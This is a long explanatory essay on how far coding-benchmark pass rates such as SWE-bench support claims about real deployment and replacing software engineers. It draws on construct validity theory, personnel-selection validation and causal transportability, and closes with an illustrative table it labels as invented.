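# When benchmark gains justify conclusions about real deployment

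## From a coding score to a claim about replacing experts

Researchers and AI companies compare AI systems using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The score people quote is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system's answer meets the rule. Pass rates have risen fast, and many people cite them as evidence that AI can do the work of software engineers and other experts, or will soon take it over. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether a model that scores 60% on a benchmark of real software issues can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives one reason to doubt this, which is that benchmark tasks are tidier and easier to check than real work. Getting from the score to a claim about replacing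 experts takes several more steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### How a SWE-bench task works

METR's question concerned SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its original tasks from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. Users of these projects file written reports, called issues, when they find a bug or want a feature. A contributor can then propose a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept by merging it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that run the code and check its output. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

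For each task, the AI system gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the system never sees. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. The others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. There is no partial credit, and no human reads the code.

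One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. A user had reported that Sphinx misformatted a section headed "Other Parameters" whenever a certain setting was on, and had pointed to the code that seemed to be at fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave this issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks, along with the full text of the code that the human fix had touched. The model found the right function, but its edit made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The model therefore failed the task, because one hidden test generated documentation with the setting off and compared the result with the correct version.

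The best model in that first round, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened to check that the issues were clear and the tests fair. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on that subset, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from AI companies' own documents.

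### Six claims between the score and the job

An argument from a pass rate to the replacement of engineers passes through these claims:

1. The system passed these tasks.
2. It would pass new tasks of the same kind.
3. It is able at software engineering.
4. It raises the output of real work.
5. It could fill the role of a software engineer.
6. Employers will replace people with it.

The record of passes comes closest to plain fact, but it describes a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model open files and run commands. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's pass rate on one SWE-bench subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The record is also misleading when weak tests let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3%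 in eight months. The auditors found some tasks whose tests barely check the requested feature.

A system's score may not predict how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind, because it may have memorized solutions to the tasks in the test. The SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a tool for building websites, whose hidden tests require a parameter with a particular name, though the task description does not explicitly call for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, and wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

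Software engineering involves much more than tasks of this kind. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the 500 tasks and earlier analyses of them. Reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer would need under an hour for about 90% of the fixes. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. A system could be good at fixing small, well-described Python bugs and still be bad at designing a new product or handling a vague request. Brand and Denain thought near-perfect scores would be strong evidence for the narrower claim that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the ability people take it to measure.

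Even a capable system may not increase the output of real work, because someone has to explain the task to it, read the result, and then fix or discard it, which can take up all the time saved. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. This gap between benchmark scores and real work is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks, outcomes or settings.

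An AI system has to meet a far lower standard to raise a worker's output than to replace the worker. Suppose a change takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and an AI system gets such changes right 60% of the time. The developer spends *r* minutes checking each attempt, catches every bad one and redoes it by hand. The expected time per change is then *r* + 0.4 × 60, or *r* + 24 minutes, so the system saves time whenever checking takes less than 36 minutes. Without the developer, 40% of the system's changes would be wrong and nobody would catch them.

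Failures also cluster on particular tasks, which further helps a developer who works with the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns to recognise the tasks it reliably completes can hand over just those, but somebody still has to do the others.

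A benchmark task has a stated goal and ends when the tests pass, whereas a role covers all of one worker's duties, including deciding what to do and being accountable for it. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe much of this kind of work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI mainly shortens the executing. So a system could speed up every engineer in a firm without being able to do any one engineer's whole job.

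METR sets similar limits on what its best-known measure, the time horizon, can show. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts that a system has a 50% chance of success. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human baseline is closer to a new hire or an outside contractor than to someone who knows the project. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and meeting goals that no algorithm can score.

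What employers will do is a further question, because it depends on costs, customers, law and the demand for software. A system that could fill the role would displace nobody if it cost more to run than the salary it saved, or if the firm kept its staff and built more software. Employers can also cut jobs before any system can do them. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) reported a survey of executives in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% of the more than 1,000 respondents had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts related to AI they had already put in place. Layoffs that executives attribute to AI are therefore poor evidence, on their own, that a system can do those jobs.

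### Levels and gains

The argument can use either a score's level or the gain between two systems on the same benchmark. In R&D World's table, the levels on SWE-Bench Pro are pass rates of 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.3% for the newer Claude Mythos 5. The gain is 11.1 percentage points, which makes the newer model's failure rate a little over a third lower than the older one's.

Different problems can distort the models' scores and the gain from one model to the next. If faulty tests made 15 in every 100 tasks impossible for any system, the pass rates on the fair tasks would be about 81% and 94%. Both published scores would then be much too low, but Mythos 5 would still be ahead by a similar margin. Contamination, meaning that a model has met the tasks or their solutions in training, can distort the gain itself. If the newer model has seen more of them, some or all of the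 gain may come from memory.

A level can also move when no system has improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with the best scaffold that OpenAI tried. The model was the same, but the set of tasks had changed. In METR's maintainer study, human review lowered the level by about 24 points, but the evidence that it also slowed the yearly gain was weak.

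A real gain on the benchmark may still do little for a team. Solving eleven more tasks in every hundred helps a good deal if those tasks were delaying the work, but hardly at all if the delay came from agreeing on what to build.

### Errors in both directions

Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. One task in the original SWE-bench comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The test passes only if the function gives a warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The system being evaluated has access to neither the discussion nor the test. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible, and a good engineer given only the issue would have failed it too.

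*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, gives more general reasons for both kinds of error. A benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic check, which also make it easy to train a model on similar tasks, so high scores may be weak evidence of how well the model handles messier work. Conversely, a system may fail a web task because it ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, although it could have done everything else. Cost also limits what a benchmark can include. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its Claude models write a single C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run, and that is too much to spend on each of several hundred benchmark tasks.

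METR also notes that the systems in its study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. It thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the rejected patches. The same score may therefore underestimate what a model could do with a generous budget and a helpful colleague, and overestimate how well it will perform when a company installs it.

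### Who relies on the inference

Buyers see these scores at product launches. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* set out the new models' benchmark results next to a statement from the payments company Stripe that Fable had compressed five months of engineering work into days. The benchmarks measure performance on test tasks, so a buyer has to judge how far they support a claim about real output. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) covered a broader claim from an employer. The chief executive of SAP, one of the largest makers of business software, predicted that human software development at the company may soon end entirely.

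The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's time-horizon measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Engineers and businesspeople widely share the graph of this measure, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. In January, METR (2026) published a clarification by one of its researchers, who thought the evidence did not fully support some of the conclusions people were drawing. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

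AI developers use the scores to decide what is safe to release. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks, OpenAI uses SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model can act on its own. For an employer, the main risk is overestimating the system and laying off people the firm still needs. Underestimating it is the greater risk for a developer making a safety decision, because a model that scores badly on faulty tasks may be more capable of acting alone than the company believes when releasing it.

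## What a test score measures: construct validity

When OpenAI uses a SWE-bench score to judge how well a model can act on its own, it treats the score as a sign of something nobody observes directly, which psychologists call a construct. Intelligence, anxiety and software engineering skill are all constructs. People infer them from patterns of behaviour, and any test samples only part of that behaviour. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when testers can claim that a score measures a construct, and some AI researchers have begun to apply their answers to benchmarks.

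### Four accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain that construct validity becomes the issue when no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality a test is meant to measure. Skill at software engineering is one such quality, since merged pull requests, satisfied customers and colleagues' opinions each capture only some of it. Cronbach and Meehl contrast this with simpler cases. An employer may give applicants a test with blocks, without caring whether anyone can handle blocks, because the score may predict job performance. This use depends on predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome that matters. If the test is a sample of the work itself, the tester can check that its items represent the work fairly.

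Their solution is a "nomological network," a system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety, unlike a theory of ambition, predicts this whole pattern.

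Testers have to state their theory of what a test measures, because people who hold different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can persuade the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Two readers of a coding score could disagree in the same way if one takes software engineering to mean fixing reported bugs and the other also includes deciding what to build.

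Cronbach and Meehl also argue that a test still works as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores and improves their schoolwork too, but is a poor measure if only the scores rise. AI companies coach their models when they train them on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, so a benchmark gain needs a similar check of whether the model also improved at work outside the benchmark.

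Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated a 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. A test can therefore be valid for one interpretation of its scores and not for another. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as SWE-bench leaves out design. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something besides the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, like the scikit-learn task with its unguessable warning, or too easy, as when a model remembers the fix.

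What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might distort a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability to use mathematics. Similarly, asking a user what a vague bug report means is a distraction in a test of writing correct patches but central to a test of software engineering.

Messick also included the social consequences of testing in validity. If a firm lays people off based on a benchmark score that ignores most of their duties, the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement, but if the score was accurate, the layoffs are a question of policy.

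In *Validation* (2006) and *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane treated validation as checking an argument. The tester writes down each inference from the observed performance to the proposed use, and the assumptions behind it, then looks for evidence on each assumption. Ambitious claims need more evidence than modest ones, which may need little.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought that validity had become too broad a concept. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they proposed that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because higher temperatures make the mercury expand. A coding benchmark would meet it only if the models differed in some real attribute and those differences caused the differences in their scores.

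These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same score. Pass rates might predict customers' satisfaction with new models very well, but only because the companies that spend most on benchmark training also spend most on customer support. Kane could accept the score as a guide to purchases as long as those spending patterns held, but Borsboom and colleagues would deny that it measured engineering skill.

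### The case for networks, and the replies

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. On the causal account, an ability such as reasoning would have to exist inside the model, but researchers who study models' internal mechanisms have mostly isolated narrow things, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a procedure for addition. Messick's and Kane's accounts don't require the ability to exist inside the model, but Freiesleben thinks they offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Cronbach and Meehl's account does help, because its nomological network specifies how reasoning relates to particular tasks and to neighbouring abilities such as working memory.

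A researcher who followed this advice would write down the network first, build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for the ability, and then check the correlations. If reasoning scores don't rise with working-memory scores as the theory predicts, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. A network for software engineering might link fixing bugs to understanding unfamiliar code and to reviewing other people's changes. If pass rates on bug fixes correlated much more strongly with a model's memory of public code than with either of those skills, the score would be measuring the wrong thing.

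Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." They also doubted that psychologists could ever build a network of relations among constructs rich enough to determine what a term means. Freiesleben answers that building one is easier for AI, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas testing the same people on many constructs is hard.

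Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need networks. A follower of Kane could still object that a network leaves open whether an employer should put a model to some use, which is what the employer wants to know. Freiesleben partly concedes this, and would borrow from Messick and Kane when considering the legal and ethical implications of scores. The method also has a discouraging record in psychology. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

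A replacement claim is about use, so Kane's method fits it better than the nomological network does. The network is still needed for the inference from fixing issues to being good at engineering in general.

### From an 80% pass rate to an engineer's job

In Kane's scheme, the claim "this model passes 80% of the tasks, so it can do a software engineer's job" relies on four unstated inferences.

| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
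|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the patches to the 80% | Patches that pass the hidden tests are correct, and patches that fail are wrong | Expert review of both passes and failures; checks for memorized solutions |
| Generalization: from these tasks to all tasks of the kind | The tasks represent the kind, and there are enough of them | The sampling method; margins of error; scores on newly written tasks |
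| Extrapolation: from such tasks to an engineer's work | Models that do well on the tasks also do well at the other duties | An analysis of the job; results on each major duty; a correlation between scores and performance at work |
| Decision: from doing the work to holding the role | The firm would do at least as well without the engineer | Trials with no engineer present; the cost of errors; a plan for who answers for them |

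Suppose a model passes 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, or 80%. Reviewers find that 10% of the passing patches are wrong and 20% of the failing ones are correct. The model has therefore solved 360 + 20 = 380 tasks, or 76%. The errors nearly cancel in the total, but a firm that trusted the tests would have merged 40 bad patches.

The margin of error for a score of 80% on the 500 tasks would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, but only if the tasks were a random sample, and benchmark builders rarely sample at random. A large share of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. A model that passed 90% of those and 70% of the others would score about 80%, but a firm that does not use Django should expect something nearer 70%.

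Extrapolating from the score to real work is harder. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, roughly as in METR's study, the model's first patch would be acceptable on about 40% of the tasks. If fixes of this size take up a quarter of an engineer's week, the benchmark doesn't directly measure the other three quarters. To draw conclusions about that work, someone would have to test the model on it or show that models that fix more issues are also better at design, code review and dealing with customers.

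The decision would remain open even if the model did well on every duty. If it made 600 changes a year and its fault rate were five percentage points higher than the engineer's, it would cause 30 extra faults. At $5,000 each, they would cost $150,000, which could wipe out the firm's salary savings. A convincing trial would leave the model in the role for months, with no engineer quietly fixing its work.

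Each of these inferences starts from the conclusion of the one before, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a gap in another. A 99% pass rate would support the first two inferences but do little to justify the decision. A weaker claim, that the model can usefully draft bug fixes for an engineer to review, needs much less evidence because the results only have to extend to similar fixes in the firm's own code.

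### What benchmark builders report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) looks for evidence of construct validity in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts divided up the papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They found that 78.2% of the papers define what the benchmark measures, but judged nearly half of those definitions contested. About 53% offer evidence of construct validity, though a paper could qualify just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching is the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

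These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and only 5.7% of its papers concern code generation.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and call it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. But they want more clarity when people read the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

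Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, asked similar questions about nine benchmarks that appear in the reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They excluded one because its introductory post said too little. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of what they measure. For the rest, the researchers inferred a construct from the tasks. For instance, they labelled SWE-bench Pro a measure of "software development capability" because its creators say it reflects the complexity of real-world development.

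Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate. The exception is Vibe Code Bench, in which models build web applications and an automated browser tests them. Two of the seven also use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model applies. FrontierCode's rubric includes the quality of the tests and whether the code follows the project's conventions, and failing any essential criterion sets the rubric score to zero. Rubrics can assess qualities that hidden tests miss, but someone still has to show that the judging model agrees with good engineers.

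Berndt and colleagues think a pass rate may be evidence that a system can implement changes, but they do not think it establishes that the system can understand requirements, design software, review code or maintain existing systems. They do not call any of the benchmarks invalid, because they did not systematically audit how the builders validated them. They note that the builders may have used validation procedures that the study did not cover. One researcher assigned the labels with help from a language model, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

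### Scores that rise together

A defender of benchmarks could argue that these omissions matter less than they seem, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904, and psychologists call the factor common to those scores *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the figure is 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In people, *g* usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

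The simplest factor model treats a system's score on test *i* as

*x*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

where *f* is the system's standing on the common factor, *l*ᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢ is everything peculiar to the test, including its faults. If the scores are standardized and the *e* terms are unrelated, two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.9 give a correlation of 0.81. On this picture the faults of individual benchmarks largely average out over many of them, and *f* could be a general ability that also shows up at work.

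The common factor predicts scores on other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a stricter test on 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic ones, meant to resemble paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu withheld each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven benchmarks. That average accounted for about 77% of the variation. So a model that has gained on many benchmarks will probably do better on another one too.

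Interpreting *f* as an ability requires a further argument. Suppose model size *s* raises every score, so that *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*s* + *u*ᵢ. This equation has the same form as the first, and the tests will correlate even if the skills behind them have nothing in common except that larger models are better at each. We cannot tell from the correlations alone whether *f* is a shared ability or just model size.

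*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, which included tracking shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that this general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When a new statistical model included size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, two large factors replaced the general one, accounting for 41% and 36%.

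Kearns's own comparisons weaken that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Size may also produce real ability, in which case adjusting for size would remove some of that ability, just as adjusting children's test scores for years of schooling would remove some of what they had learned.

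Zhu used release dates in place of model sizes, which companies seldom publish for their best models. The dominant factor followed release date fairly closely (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for date cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no drop. Zhu points out that newer models are better, so the date trend includes real progress. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Several factors together predicted them slightly better than the plain average did when Zhu used linear methods, but the average did better with tree-based methods. A benchmark's resemblance to paid work is therefore weak evidence that it measures something exam-style tests miss.

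Benchmarks can also produce similar rankings because they share a scoring format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that rankings on benchmarks of different subjects, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. The study did not look at coding as a category, but nearly all the benchmarks Berndt and colleagues reviewed report pass rates. If several of them rank the same model first, part of that agreement may come from the way they are scored.

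Even if test scores reflect a real general ability, the best model on every test could still be unable to do the job. Correlations between scores depend on how models compare with each other, not on whether any of them does well enough for the employer. If every model failed equally at some duty, such as winning back an angry customer, scores on that duty would not vary, so it could not appear in any factor.

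### Whether human correlations hold for AI

An applicant who solves a coding problem in an interview can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and recognise when a request makes no sense. The interviewer doesn't need to test these abilities because nearly everyone who can solve the problem has them. A buyer of an AI system can't assume that a model that solves the problem has them too. In people, reasoning and working memory go together, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

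In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a leading theory of human abilities to the scores of 591 models. Kearns recounts that they could not get an acceptable fit when they kept the theory's abilities separate, so they settled for a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. AI systems also have their own uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis whose second component identifies models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

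The strong correlations among AI scores partly reflect which models the researchers compare. A sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones is a bit like one that runs from seven-year-olds to adults, in which almost any two tests of knowledge would correlate. Buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of each other, and one score probably predicts another less well within that narrower range. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. A correlation that held last year may therefore not hold for the next generation of models.

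### How employers validate hiring tests

Personnel psychologists avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring job performance. They test people, record how well those people later do the job, usually from supervisors' ratings, and correlate the two. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pooled such studies and estimated average correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, most resemble coding benchmarks. Their correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance, which is enough to help a firm choose among a hundred applicants but leaves a lot of doubt about how any one of them will perform.

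An equivalent study of AI would put many models to work in comparable jobs and correlate their test pass rates with their results on the job. However, there are few distinct frontier models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Newer models might well replace all 20 before the study ended.

Employers who cannot run their own validity study sometimes rely on one from another workplace. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) set the conditions for doing so when a hiring test screens out a disproportionate share of applicants of some race, sex or ethnic group. The study must clearly show that the test is valid, and job analyses must show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study should also have examined whether the test is fair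 to the relevant groups in the employer's labour market, though the Guidelines allow some leeway if it did not and the employer cannot feasibly check. The employer may not rely on the study if other differences between the workplaces are likely to affect validity significantly. A test's reputation and its publisher's promotional literature do not count as evidence of validity.

The Guidelines also let an employer defend a test as a sample of the work, as a typing test is for typists. This defence does not extend to tests of general traits such as intelligence or judgement. By that standard, SWE-bench could qualify as a sample of bug fixing in Python projects, but its tasks alone could not justify a claim about engineering judgement.

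The rules cover the selection of people, but a firm could apply the same conditions to a coding benchmark. It would need a study linking pass rates to performance in some job, and then an analysis showing that its own job is similar enough. For a bank whose engineers maintain 40-year-old payment software, fixing small issues in Django would overlap with only part of their work. Researchers can work out whether such a difference matters by using selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes that mark where two settings may differ.

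## When a result carries over to another setting: transportability

A bank choosing a coding model knows how much better the newer model did on a benchmark, and wants to know how much better it will do on the bank's own tasks. Doctors face the same problem when they want to use a treatment that was tested in a trial in another city. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that most writing on this problem lists what can go wrong and seldom states the assumptions under which a result does carry over. They work out those assumptions for the case where researchers have run an experiment in one setting, the source, and can only make observations in another, the target. An effect is transportable if the data from both settings, together with assumptions about where the settings differ, are enough to compute it for the target.

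### Setting a variable versus observing it

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles to measure how a treatment X affects an outcome Y, and they want to know what the effect would be in New York. Outside the trial, older people seek the treatment more often, and age also affects the outcome, so a comparison of treated and untreated people would partly be a comparison of older and younger people.

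P(y | x) is the probability of outcome *y* among people who happened to receive treatment *x*, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of *y* if somebody gave *x* to everyone. Pearl and Bareinboim define the second quantity using a causal model, which is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on unmeasured background factors. The do-operator replaces the equation that determines X with the constant *x* and leaves the other equations alone. A randomized trial does much the same thing in practice, because a coin toss replaces people's own decisions about treatment.

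### Marking where two settings differ

A causal diagram shows such a model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the Los Angeles diagram, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to outcome and from treatment to outcome. A selection diagram adds a square node S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the cities. Suppose New Yorkers are older on average and the other mechanisms are the same in both cities. Then S points only to age.

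The missing arrows are the strong assumptions. Leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome means assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. If the researchers can't rule out a difference anywhere, they have to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and then they can't conclude anything about New York from the trial.

A set of measured variables Z is sufficient for transport if, once someone has set X and we know Z, learning which city a person lives in doesn't help us predict Y. Researchers can check this by deleting every arrow into X, since the experimenter has overridden whatever used to determine it, and then tracing each path from S to Y to see whether Z blocks it. Knowing age blocks the path S → age → Y. But a path through a variable where two arrows meet is blocked until we learn that variable's value. For example, two coin tosses are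 unrelated, but once we know that at least one came up tails, learning that one was heads lets us infer that the other was tails.

When Z is sufficient and the treatment does not affect it, the effect in New York follows in two steps. P∗ stands for probabilities in New York, P for those in Los Angeles, and Σz for a sum over all values of Z:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P∗(y | do(x), z) P∗(z | do(x))

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

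The first line is ordinary averaging. In the second, which is the transport formula, P∗(z) replaces P∗(z | do(x)) because treating people doesn't change their age, and the Los Angeles effect at each age replaces the New York one because Z is sufficient. The researchers can therefore predict the effect in New York without running a trial there, by combining the age-specific results from the trial with the ages of New Yorkers from a census.

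The formula can give a wrong answer if Z is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency has no effect on treatment or outcome but varies with age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged average may be wrong. The researchers can't distinguish these cases using only data on treatment, proficiency and outcome, so they need to know why proficiency differs between the cities.

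### A case where no formula exists

In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove that some effects cannot be transported. Their simplest case has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that affects both, and an arrow from S to the outcome. The proof describes two possible worlds in which all the available data are the same but the effect in the target is different.

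Suppose half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and those who have it always take a certain drug when left to choose, while the others never do. In the source city, people recover only when they go against their habit, so nobody recovers when free to choose, and half recover in a trial that gives everyone the drug. In the target city, where nobody has run a trial, everyone who is left to choose recovers. People there might recover whatever they do, or only when they follow their habit. If the city gave everyone the drug, all of them would recover in the first case but only half in the second. Researchers could not determine which explanation is right by collecting more data of the same kinds.

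Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a correct transport formula or identifies the part of the diagram that makes one impossible. This impossibility depends on the diagram and the available data. An experiment in the target city would settle the matter, and further knowledge about how the drug works might too.

### An old model, a new model and vague tasks

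Pearl and Bareinboim wrote about trials on people. The rest of this example applies their formula and conditions to coding models, and all its figures are invented.

Let X be the choice of model, Y success on a task and Z how clear the task's specification is. A benchmark is an experiment on X, because the researchers decide which model attempts each task, and they usually have every model attempt all of them. Each model's pass rates on clearly and vaguely specified tasks therefore estimate P(y | do(x), z).

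| | Clear tasks | Vague tasks | Benchmark (90% clear) | Workplace (30% clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| New model | 85% | 25% | 79% | 43% |
| Gain | 25 points | 5 points | 23 points | 11 points |

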